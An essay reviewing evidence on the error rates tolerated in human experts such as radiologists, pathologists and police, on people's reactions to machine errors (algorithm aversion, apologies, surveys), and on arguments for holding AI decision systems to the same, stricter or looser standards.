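# How much uncertainty to accept from a machine that does a person's job, and how to test it

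## What an uncertain task is, and what room for error people are given

An uncertain task is one in which even a competent person cannot be sure of the right answer when deciding. Examples include reading a chest X-ray, forecasting tomorrow's weather, and judging whether a man reaching into his coat is about to draw a gun. Society grants the people who do this work a tolerance, which is the amount and kind of error it accepts without withdrawing its trust.

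Machines now do some of the same work. Of the roughly 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, about three-quarters were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. To judge whether such a machine should get the same room for error as a radiologist, it helps to know how much room radiologists get and what they have to do to keep it.

### Three sources of uncertainty

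One source of uncertainty is chance in the outcome. Suppose a forecaster knows that rain follows mornings like this one three times in ten. She still can't know whether it will rain this afternoon. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on machine-learning classifiers, defines it as the uncertainty that someone would still face if they knew the true probabilities. If the forecaster has to choose between "dry" and "wet", "dry" is her best answer, and it will be wrong on three such days in ten.

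Missing information is a different source of uncertainty. When a mechanic hears a knock from an engine he has not opened, the cause already exists. He may lack experience of what such knocks usually mean, which he could gain by working on more engines. He may also lack information that he can get only by looking inside this one.

The third source is disagreement among experts about what counts as right. Two teachers read the same essay against the same marking guide, and one passes it while the other fails it. No later event will settle the matter. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion* (2026), which deals with how people label feelings, gives a way to put a number on this. Keep the instructions fixed and ask more and more judges until the shares settle. Write θ_c(x) for the share who would give answer c to case x. The lowest error that any predictor of their verdicts can reach is then

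e(x) = 1 − max_c θ_c(x).

If 60% of an unlimited panel would pass the essay, the best possible marker passes it too, and still contradicts 40% of the panel. Asking more teachers makes the 60% more precise but does nothing to the 40%. (How to score a machine on such a case is a separate problem.)

These figures are floors, the error rates that remain even when no one makes a mistake. A forecaster who announced "wet" on every morning of this kind would be wrong seven days in ten, four more than the floor of three. A better forecaster would have avoided the extra four.

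In practice the floor is hard to locate, partly because it moves. *JUCAL* notes that measuring something further about a case can shrink even the "irreducible" part, as opening the engine would. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply these terms to language models, argues that the border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the definitions and the class of models chosen. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the standard measure attributes all the uncertainty to missing knowledge, yet no amount of training data reduces it. On Young's account, whether uncertainty can be removed depends on what kind of data one can acquire. If a hospital adds a second scan, for example, some errors that were unavoidable last year become avoidable. It therefore seems sensible to fix the information, the time and the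 instructions first, and then ask how well the best judge could do with them.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a 1997 experiment by Tudor and colleagues that changed only the clinical information radiologists had. Five experienced radiologists reported on plain X-rays, some normal and some not, first without this information and then, five months later, with it. Their mean accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, so missing clinical information explains about three points of the shortfall. The experiment cannot show how much of the remaining 20 points was unavoidable and how much a better radiologist would have avoided, and nobody knows this for most real tasks.

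### How often competent people err, or change their minds

Radiologists' mistakes are unusually easy to study, because the image stays on file and a colleague can read it again. Brady, drawing on the work of Leonard Berlin, puts the day-to-day error rate at 3–5% of reported studies and the average in retrospective reviews at about 30%. Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of cases, since retrospective reviews often start from patients who turned out to be ill. In 1981, Forrest and colleagues reviewed earlier chest X-rays of people with lung cancer and found that radiologists had missed visible lesions in 40% of them. Reviewers also find more when they know the outcome. When Harvey and colleagues had earlier mammograms of breast cancer patients reread in 1993, reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know the outcome and in 75% when they did.

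In 2026, *Knowable Magazine* still gave the 3–5% figure, together with a worldwide total of about 40 million errors a year. Brady gives the same total, which is 4% of one billion examinations, so the magazine appears to be repeating the old estimate rather than reporting a new measurement. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* provides a direct count from an audit of 993 urgent CT and MRI examinations that trainees had reported. Consultants disagreed with 144 of the reports (14.5%), and in 56 cases (5.6%) the difference was enough to alter the patient's management.

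Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, distinguish a discrepancy, where two readings differ, from an error, where a reading is wrong by some suitable reference answer. Two radiologists may simply hold different opinions on an unclear case, as *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* points out. Agreement doesn't prove that a reading is correct, since both readers can reach the same wrong interpretation.

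People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Three abdominal radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 CT scans without knowing who had reported them first; half of the original reports were their own. In the 2010 results, which Brady cites, they had major disagreements with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. With so few scans, the difference between those rates may be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why both are so high.

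*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of readings, from 751 pathologists in 63 countries who took training in 2016 and 2017. They estimated the share of a tumour's cells that carry the protein PD-L1, which helps to decide whether the patient gets a particular drug. At the important cut-off of 50%, 12.7% of 16,214 readings fell on the opposite side from the reference answer, a consensus of three experts. On one slide the experts had agreed on 60%, but the pathologists averaged 44.6% and nearly half of them scored it below 50%, so it is not obvious that the experts were right.

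Some of the pathologists scored 15 of the slides again the next day, under new labels. In 8.6% of the 4,441 pairs of readings, the two scores fell on opposite sides of the 50% line. If each slide has a correct side, one reading in each of those pairs was wrong, so at least 4.3% of all the readings were wrong. This minimum doesn't depend on experts agreeing which side was correct. The organisers had chosen slides close to the cut-offs, so routine work should produce fewer errors.

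The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners judged some of the same pairs of prints again after about seven months. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of those who changed their answer changed it to "inconclusive", which is a milder failure than going from a match to an exclusion.

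### The terms on which institutions forgive error

Courts allow a doctor to be wrong if the doctor used reasonable care. In a Wisconsin appeal that Brady quotes, the judges asked whether the radiologist had used the skill and care that a reasonable physician would use in similar circumstances, and they accepted that a diligent radiologist can miss something that looks obvious in retrospect. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many US courts follow, revised its own standard in 2024. Under the new wording, quoted in Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a doctor owes the patient the care, skill and knowledge that comparable providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances. The older test relied on customary practice. Under the new test a jury may override custom, so a doctor who makes a mistake may be held liable even for doing what the whole profession does. But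 Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) warn in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that many courts will continue to rely on prevailing practice for now.

The police get the same kind of allowance. US courts judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for split-second judgements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excessive Force and the Fourth Amendment*. The allowance has limits. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a case about a fatal shooting at a traffic stop near Houston in 2016, the US Supreme Court held that deadly force must be objectively reasonable in the totality of the circumstances. Courts must therefore consider everything that led up to the shot, not only the moment of danger, according to Law360's *Justices Say Context Matters When Evaluating Use Of Force*.

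The case also shows how the legal system handles errors by judges, whose tasks are uncertain too. A federal court dismissed the civil suit and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal, but the Supreme Court unanimously found that both had erred, Law360 reports. The legal system can tolerate a wrong ruling because another court can reverse it on appeal.

Second opinions serve the same purpose faster. When consultants reread the trainees' scans, they guarded against errors as well as measuring them. Brady cites a 2007 study in which specialist neuroradiologists reread brain and spine scans that general radiologists had reported, and found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%.

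People must also show a minimum level of competence before they start the work, often through a licence or certificate. Bänfer and colleagues give an example. To earn a certificate of completion on the two-day course, a pathologist had to reach at least 85% agreement both with the experts and with his or her own earlier readings, at both cut-offs. Across the one-day and two-day courses together, 30% of participants fell short. Pathologists are therefore allowed up to 15% disagreement, but only after showing that they can stay within that limit. Brady adds that doctors increasingly have to take part in quality programmes to keep their licence.

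In aviation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which the United Kingdom retained in amended form, defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their experience and training. This protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In return, pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others must report safety occurrences within 72 hours of learning of them, barring exceptional circumstances. A pilot who conceals an incident breaches this duty even if the original mistake was excusable.

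What happens after an error depends on the kind of error. Burti and colleagues describe the version of just culture that hospitals have adopted. An honest slip calls for a search for its causes, since punishment would be unfair and would teach nobody anything. A person who failed to see a risk, or wrongly thought it justified, should get coaching, and someone who consciously disregarded a risk may face a sanction. Brady mentions a 2012 peer-review scheme in which serious discrepancies went through several stages of review and could end in punitive action against the radiologist.

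Brady concedes that the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable performance is somewhat arbitrary, and he cites research in which the results of malpractice suits often correlated with how badly the patient was hurt rather than with whether anyone had been negligent. Still, the room for error that people are given clearly depends on more than an error rate. It covers errors that a careful and qualified person could make, and it lasts only as long as that person works under review, admits mistakes and can be retrained or removed.

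### The 2019 proposal to extend the allowance to machines

Homaifar, Karimoddini and colleagues (2019) proposed something similar for machines in *Operationalizing Autonomy*, an article in IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine that mostly concerned unmanned ground vehicles and aircraft. They used "operational autonomy" to mean, roughly, taking systems that act without a person in the loop out of the laboratory and into real missions and streets. One of their examples already had authority, meaning permission to decide a stated class of cases without prior human approval. It was a collision-avoidance system in a military aircraft that takes the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground and returns it to a safe state.

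Homaifar and colleagues argued that engineers who test such systems had long relied on analytic models, in which a given input leads to a predictable output, but that autonomous systems do not fit these models. Testers would therefore have to accept a different standard, based on what the article calls a new science. The standard might specify that a system does what it is supposed to do most of the time, "for example, 80%", and that its behaviour in the other 20% is unpredictable or cannot be modelled precisely. They wrote that this would have to suffice and was probably the best anyone could expect. In their conclusion, they repeated that the standard has to be below 100%, and added that people must agree on it separately for each environment and use, because results from one do not carry over to another.

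The 80% is an illustration with no data behind it. It isn't comparable to the 80% accuracy of Tudor's radiologists, because the two percentages measure different things. A forecasting system that gives the best answer when the chance of rain is three in ten has worked correctly, even if it then rains.

The greater difficulty is with the other 20%, because the 2019 standard sets the amount of error but not the kind, and nearly everything institutions demand of people concerns the kind. Radiologists' errors, for example, follow known patterns. Brady reports that Kim and Mansfield classified 1,269 of them in 2014 and found that in 42% the radiologist had missed a visible abnormality, and in 22% had stopped looking after finding a first one. A department can plan around errors like those. Leaving the kind of error open is also in tension with the article's conclusion, which says that a machine's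 decisions can generally be more predictable than a human's because programmers can set its boundaries.

Homaifar and colleagues recognised that a performance figure alone would not be enough. They wrote that arguably the most important gap in testing was the inability to evaluate trust while measuring how well the system performs. They also worried about the operator, the person who uses, supervises or answers for the machine's decisions, and gave the examples of drivers who follow satellite navigation blindly or fall asleep at the wheel. An unpredictable fifth is much more dangerous if the operator has stopped watching for it.

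Taking away a machine's licence does not punish it, and its operator will have to file the report within 72 hours. People disagree about whether machines should therefore be held to a stricter standard than people, a looser one or the same one. Whoever is responsible for putting such a machine to work has to decide which standard it must meet, which tests would show that it does, and when the results justify letting it make decisions without a person checking them first.

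## How people react to the same error by a person and by a machine

People often lose trust in a machine after a mistake they would overlook in a colleague. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, where "algorithm" can mean anything from a simple scoring formula to a modern AI system. Many experiments have found the effect, but in others it shrinks, disappears or reverses, depending on what kind of error people see, what they are asked about it, and whether they think of the machine or the person as the newcomer.

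### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known evidence, from five studies in which people forecast real outcomes and then chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay. In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read a past applicant's details, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that applicant had done relative to classmates. The model predicted the same outcome from the same data.

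Some participants first saw the model's forecast and the true result for each of 15 applicants. Others saw only the results of their own forecasts, some saw both, and some skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. The other studies, with 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants, varied the design.

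The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had watched it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. In most of the studies, the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgement, so some of the effect could come from people forgiving their own errors. But the aversion also appeared in the last study, where the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

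Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a more direct comparison. University of Wisconsin researchers asked 160 undergraduates to forecast hospital room scheduling, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist. The students reported equal trust in both at the start. After seven of the 14 trials, they received faulty advice. Use of the computer then fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human adviser fell by only about 5%.

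Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may be a reaction to blatant mistakes, whether a machine or a person makes them. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise recognise with confidence. Such mistakes put participants off a predictive model in one experiment, and a large language model in another, more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot. In both experiments, participants reacted in much the same way to a person who had made a blatant mistake. The researchers also repeated an influential earlier study and concluded that blatant mistakes had contributed to the aversion it found.

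### How much error people say they would accept

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the introduction of an AI system for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis at a Copenhagen hospital. A local expert thought the system got its first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year planning the introduction and was surprised by its own sudden scepticism. At a morning meeting, it asked the radiology department's staff, including secretaries, how often people may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often AI may. The mean answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

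This was an informal poll by phone app, and its result is fragile. The means cover 44 people because the team excluded one other respondent as an outlier. That person would have accepted errors in 30% of reports by people and 80% of reports by AI. Including them would shrink the gap from 4.5 points to about 3.3, and a rough recalculation from the published figures suggests that the gap would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Everyone also answered the question about people first, and they may have chosen their figure for AI by lowering that first answer.

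Lenskjold and colleagues cite research in which people reading knee X-rays disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knees in a yes-or-no scoring, and in which the same AI system had an error rate of 13%. The error rate staff would accept from people was therefore close to actual human performance, while the rate they would accept from AI was about half the system's actual rate.

In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) report how well 632 clinicians in Australia and New Zealand thought AI would have to perform. The respondents, surveyed in 2019, worked in ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology or radiation oncology. For disease screening, 64.1% thought that AI would have to perform better than the average specialist, and 80.1% thought so for helping a specialist to reach a diagnosis. Some wanted AI to outperform even the best specialist,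 including 30.9% of the radiologists and radiation oncologists for diagnostic support. Response rates ranged from 5.1% to 20.4% across the three professional colleges. Four in five respondents had never used AI in their clinical work, so the answers mostly express expectations.

Surprisingly, clinicians demanded more of a system that leaves the decision to them. Perhaps they saw little value in advice no better than their own judgement. If so, they were demanding usefulness, and we can infer little from that about whether they would forgive the system's mistakes.

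Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, found that survey respondents required self-driving vehicles to be safer than those with human drivers. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* points out that people's faith in such cars also depends on how they perceive the cars' performance, so a good safety record may not be enough to win them over.

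### When the machine already has the job

Most studies compare an unfamiliar machine with a person who already does the work. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested whether people treat the machine more harshly because it is the newcomer. Each of the 1,199 participants read one of two invented cases. In the first (594 participants), either an admissions officer or an algorithm reviewed a college's old applications as a test and missed 16 of the 30 students who had gone on to fail. In the second (605 participants), either an analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

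Participants were also randomly assigned to learn that either people or algorithms were the conventional method. This method had been in use for ten years, 85% of comparable organisations used it, and the system depended on it.

Participants rated algorithms' errors more harshly than people's, whether people or algorithms were described as the conventional choice. On a six-point scale that combined severity and concern, the gap in the admissions case was 0.78 points when people were conventional and 0.31 when algorithms were. For loudspeakers, the gaps were 0.69 and 0.23. Participants' choice of method for the future changed far more between the two descriptions than their ratings did. The table shows the share who still recommended the kind of decision-maker that had made the errors.

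| Case | Conventional method | Recommended people after a person's errors | Recommended algorithms after an algorithm's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | People | 55.5% | 10.8% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 18.0% | 19.3% |
| Loudspeakers | People | 48.3% | 6.0% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 7.2% | 30.7% |

Human officers lost most of their support over the same 16 missed students once algorithms had become the convention. Some of this may be reasonable, because the description implied that the conventional method would be hard to replace. The experiment also changed all three features together, so we can't tell which one mattered. The researchers did not preregister either study, meaning they didn't publish their analysis plan beforehand. But the swings are too large to ignore. If they carry over to real workplaces, people will become more forgiving of machines as machines become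 the usual method, and may become too forgiving.

### After the apology

A person who makes a mistake can apologise, and designers can make a machine do the same. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of a research paper, describes two experiments in which an AI or a human expert gave accurate estimates, then made a large error, and in most versions apologised. The researchers measured reliance, which is how far people follow the advice, as distinct from how much they say they trust it. Their measure was the weight of advice, usually calculated as

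weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg from the adviser and settles on 70 kg, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. After an error and an apology, this weight fell by 0.45 for AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. People's stated confidence did not show this difference. A simple apology from the AI did not restore reliance. When the task had an objectively right answer, reliance recovered better if the AI blamed an outside cause, such as the images people had given it, than if it admitted its own limitations. The summary doesn't include sample sizes, so the difference of 0.11 is best treated as provisional.

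Kox (2025) found no difference in how participants in a simulated military mission reacted to an error by a virtual human and the same error by a robot. The partner led the way and failed to warn of a danger. Some participants heard that it had not detected the threat, which repaired their view of its ability, benevolence and integrity. Others heard that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route despite the risk, which repaired only their view of its ability.

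Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) reports an experiment with 240 participants in which a robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored trust after three mistakes. The result concerns robots, and a human colleague who made three mistakes in a row might not regain full trust either.

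People's stated trust may also be a poor guide to their behavior. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, the joint performance of people and AI returned to its earlier level after a phase of AI errors. People's reported reliance on the AI also recovered, but their stated trust did not.

### Where machines get equal or better treatment

People do not always become averse to a machine after seeing it err. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster in a statistical prediction task. The aversion to the AI disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger.

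Patients may also care less about who decides than the professionals' surveys suggest. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) asked readers of a UK charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of having their eye scans read. The options varied in the error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), the wait for a result, whether a person or AI read the scan first, and whether a second reader checked it. The error rate accounted for 34.4% of the total weight in the rankings, the second reader for 33.6%, the wait for 21.1%, and the choice between a human and an AI first reader for 10.9%. On average, patients had almost no preference between a human and an AI first reader. They clearly wanted a second reader, but whether that reader was a person or AI made no significant difference to them.

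Only 181 of the 374 people who began the survey finished it, and the sample was self-selected. Perhaps the most frequent written comment was that AI should assist while a human makes the final decision, which fits poorly with the rankings. The analysis also assumed that each feature counts independently of the others, so it could not detect a patient who would accept a 10% error rate from a doctor but only 5% from a machine, a pattern that seemed to appear in the Copenhagen poll. The study is good evidence that these patients had no general objection to AI, but much weaker evidence about whether they would allow it as many errors as a doctor.

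In some settings people forgive a machine's error more readily than a person's. McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri* describes an experiment about a fictitious investment firm that had made a costly mistake. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants rated the brand at 4.55 when they read that an algorithm was at fault and at 3.63 when they read that a person was. They also held the company less responsible for the algorithm's error. In a further experiment, people were less lenient when the algorithm had an identity of its own. These are judgements of the company, so a customer could excuse the firm and still refuse to let the algorithm manage her savings.

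Experts can also leave more of an error uncorrected, without meaning to, when they think a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had education experts review identical student work next to a deliberately wrong score, randomly labelled as human or AI. When the score was too harsh, the error that remained after the experts' corrections was 22% larger under the AI label, but the label made no difference when the score was too lenient. The experts may have believed the harsh AI-labelled scores were correct, rather than noticing the errors and forgiving them.

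Two meta-analyses examine whether people generally prefer AI or a person, not how they react to an error. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations where they considered it more capable than a person and saw no need to tailor the task to an individual (MIT Sloan gives the example of predicting a product's sales). Otherwise they preferred people by 0.50 standard deviations. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

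### Why the reactions might differ

In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants turned away from an AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human forecaster, so they seem to have been comparing the AI with a person. Performing worse than they had expected of the AI was not enough by itself to turn them away. This is evidence against the simple version of an old explanation, that any error by a machine shocks people because they expect machines to be perfect.

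A better-supported explanation is that people assume algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice for this reason, and that pointing out that an algorithm can learn could reduce the aversion. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, so one bad system can damage the reputation of others. They apparently did so because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn.

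The assumption that machines don't learn from their mistakes is often right in medicine, although Reich and colleagues call it often faulty. Lenskjold and colleagues note that the AI devices approved by the US regulator are usually "locked", meaning they give the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. A radiologist who learns of a mistake may avoid it next time, but a locked device will repeat it until someone changes the software. It therefore makes sense to treat the device's error as a sign that it will make more.

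Hidalgo and colleagues propose instead that people judge other people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Suppose a paramedic and a triage program each send a patient to the wrong ward. On this account, we may forgive the paramedic if she meant well, but we judge the program by what happened to the patient. Kox's experiment only partly fits this, because participants found a risky choice harder to forgive than a failure of detection in both the robot and the virtual human. They evidently gave some weight to intention when judging the robot too.

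Dietvorst and Bharti offer an explanation that does not assume people dislike machines. In their view, people are most sensitive to the first small departures from a perfect answer and care less about each further unit of error, which leads them to prefer a variable judge who is sometimes exactly right. In an invented example, a model is always off by 4 points, while a human judge is exactly right half the time and off by 10 points the other half, so her average error is 5. If displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the model causes √4 = 2 units every time, while the human causes an average of (0 + √10)/2 ≈ 1.6. People would then choose the human, although her average error is larger.

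Whether that choice is a mistake depends on the task. In the first of the 2015 studies, a forecast earned a dollar if it fell within five percentiles of the true value and nothing otherwise, so a large miss earned the same as a moderate one. When someone estimates the dose of a dangerous drug, large misses matter most.

These reactions are therefore not enough to decide whether machines should face a double standard. Some reflect real differences, such as a locked device's inability to learn, but others depend on which method came first, which does not affect how many patients or applicants the machine will get wrong. If the Copenhagen department had adopted 6.8% as its limit, it could not have known which kind of reaction the limit reflected.

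## Whether to hold the machine to the same standard as people, a stricter one or a looser one

A hospital that adopted the error limits from Lenskjold and colleagues' Copenhagen poll would reject a machine that misread 8% of knee X-rays but keep employing people who misread 11%. Holding machines and people to different requirements for the same task is a double standard. Some philosophers, lawyers and doctors think it is indefensible. Others defend it, and a few would hold the machine to the looser standard.

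People who debate which standard to apply to the machine don't always have the same requirement in mind. One wants fewer errors, another wants a fuller explanation of each decision, and another wants somebody to answer for any harm. Each demand needs its own argument, because someone can consistently want the machine to have the same error rate as a person but explain its decisions more fully.

### Equal harm

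One argument for holding machines and people to the same standard is that a missed tumour does the same damage whether a radiologist or a program missed it. Suppose a region's radiologists miss 100 treatable cancers a year and a machine would miss 80 equally serious ones. If the health service rejects the machine because its limit for machines is 50, the radiologists will miss 20 more cancers a year than the machine would have.

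Machines can already make fewer errors than people on some narrow tasks. Healthcare in Europe's *AI weeds out unremarkable chest X-rays* reports a 2024 study by Plesner and colleagues, in which a commercial tool's rate of critical misses was equal to or lower than that of radiologists. Two chest radiologists had labelled just under 40% of nearly 2,000 X-rays unremarkable and the rest remarkable, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*. When the researchers set the tool to catch 99.9% of the remarkable X-rays, it correctly cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones, or about a tenth of the set. At 98%, it cleared 52.7%, or about a fifth of the set. At any setting above 95.4%, it had fewer critical misses than the original radiology reports. Only one radiologist graded the misses, so the comparison depends on that person's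 judgement.

Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, accepts that people have good reason to mistrust AI. Nobody understands its decisions well, so its behaviour in an unexpected situation is hard to predict. But he objects that people don't extend this mistrust to radiologists, whose biases and idiosyncrasies researchers have documented thoroughly. Since radiology aims at the most accurate reading, he argues, we should expect similar things of both and be wary of both. We could therefore apply one standard by checking radiologists more, not only by going easier on machines.

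### How much explanation to demand

The best-known argument for holding machines to the same standard as people concerns explanation. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators in fields such as medicine and law to be able to require more transparent systems, even if they were somewhat less accurate. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human decision-makers could not meet this standard.

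The reasons a loan officer gives for refusing an applicant don't reveal the mental process behind the refusal, which the applicant's clothes may have strongly influenced. Judges give long written reasons, yet research that Zerilli and colleagues cite suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly. Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suspect people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

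Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels of explaining behaviour: the physics, the design, and the beliefs and desires that make the behaviour reasonable. If someone asks why Mary stayed in on Saturday, a friend might say that she is saving for a house, and people accept that answer without knowing what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of machine decisions to work at this level too. A car insurer might tell a customer that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. The amount of scrutiny should depend on the stakes. Programs used in parole decisions and medical screening need both certification and regular performance checks, while certification may be enough for a program that ranks web pages.

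Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. A stabilising system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the plane's nose down. Explained in terms of beliefs and desires, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That explanation leaves out the design fault engineers needed to find, which was that one bad sensor could bring down the plane. Engineers can inspect and change such a design much more easily than anyone can change how a pilot's brain works. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we bear more responsibility for what algorithms do than for what other people do, and should by default demand more of algorithms.

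They add that some programs may have no reasons that a person could recognise. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each standing for the colour of a pixel. Its verdict on whether a picture contains a dog might turn on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³.

Nobody can translate the classifier's computation into a belief about dogs. Other software can produce an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but no one can confirm that it matches what the classifier computed, so people can explain only the classifier's design.

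The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they concern explanations for different audiences. A customer who has lost a discount wants to know what she could change, while an accident investigator wants to know what broke. Investigators look for mechanical causes in people as well. Günther and Kasirzadeh give the example of a patient whose neurological disorder makes him swear involuntarily, which nobody would explain by his beliefs. If the principle is to make every decision-maker as open to inspection as is feasible at a reasonable cost, it applies equally to people and machines, but reveals more about machines. It does not settle how many errors to accept. Günther and Kasirzadeh allow that the default might be set aside where it would block a powerful but opaque system. A hospital that rejected the more accurate of two programs because it was harder to explain would have to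 justify the extra missed tumours.

### Unfamiliar errors and repeated ones

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, concedes that people are as opaque as machines but argues that this is irrelevant. Human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and comparatively safe, because human minds evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change fast, and programmers build them from different data for different goals. Hill argues that human racism will continue in predictable ways, but that an AI may discriminate in new ways and hide it better. Part of the argument rests on the fear that a very capable AI could destroy humanity while carrying out its instructions. The point about unfamiliar errors holds without that fear, because a radiology department can plan around its radiologists' familiar mistakes but not around kinds of error it has never seen.

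Hill supports the contrast with general facts about evolution and software, not with counts of errors. He accepts that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had long observed. His argument therefore supports a stricter demand for evidence about new systems, which could be relaxed for a particular system as its record grows, though an updated version might have to build a new record.

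A machine can also repeat the same flaw everywhere it is used. In the Swedish interview study *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, two participants worried that systematic errors by AI could be catastrophic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. Zerilli and colleagues argue, however, that some people's decisions also affect millions. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and we scrutinise it more closely because the stakes are high, not because the judges are human.

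A machine with the same error rate as people makes as many mistakes in total, but its mistakes may be more concentrated. Suppose 200 radiologists each read 5,000 scans a year and miss something important in 1% of them, which makes 10,000 misses. A machine that reads the same million scans with the same error rate also makes 10,000. The radiologists' misses are spread over many kinds of case, and a colleague may catch some of them. If most of the machine's misses are one rare type of tumour, patients with that tumour fare badly at every hospital that uses it, and a second opinion from another hospital with the same machine doesn't help. Mistakes that several judges, or copies of one machine, make on the same cases are called shared errors. Once somebody notices the flaw, one software correction can reach every site, while retraining 200 radiologists takes years. The risk of shared errors is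 therefore a reason to look harder for concentrated mistakes and to be able to withdraw the machine quickly, but not to demand a lower average error rate.

### Who answers for the harm

A program can't lose its licence for carelessness, as a radiologist can. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this difference justifies holding programs to a stricter standard of transparency. We threaten people with dismissal and disgrace because they have motives that can lead them astray. A machine has no such motives, so in their view punishment only brings people up to the level machines are already at.

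This overlooks the incentives of those who sell and use the machine. A manufacturer may want to sell early, and a hospital may want to save on staff. If neither is held liable for the machine's errors, they still have those incentives, but the worker who used to face the consequences of a mistake is no longer there.

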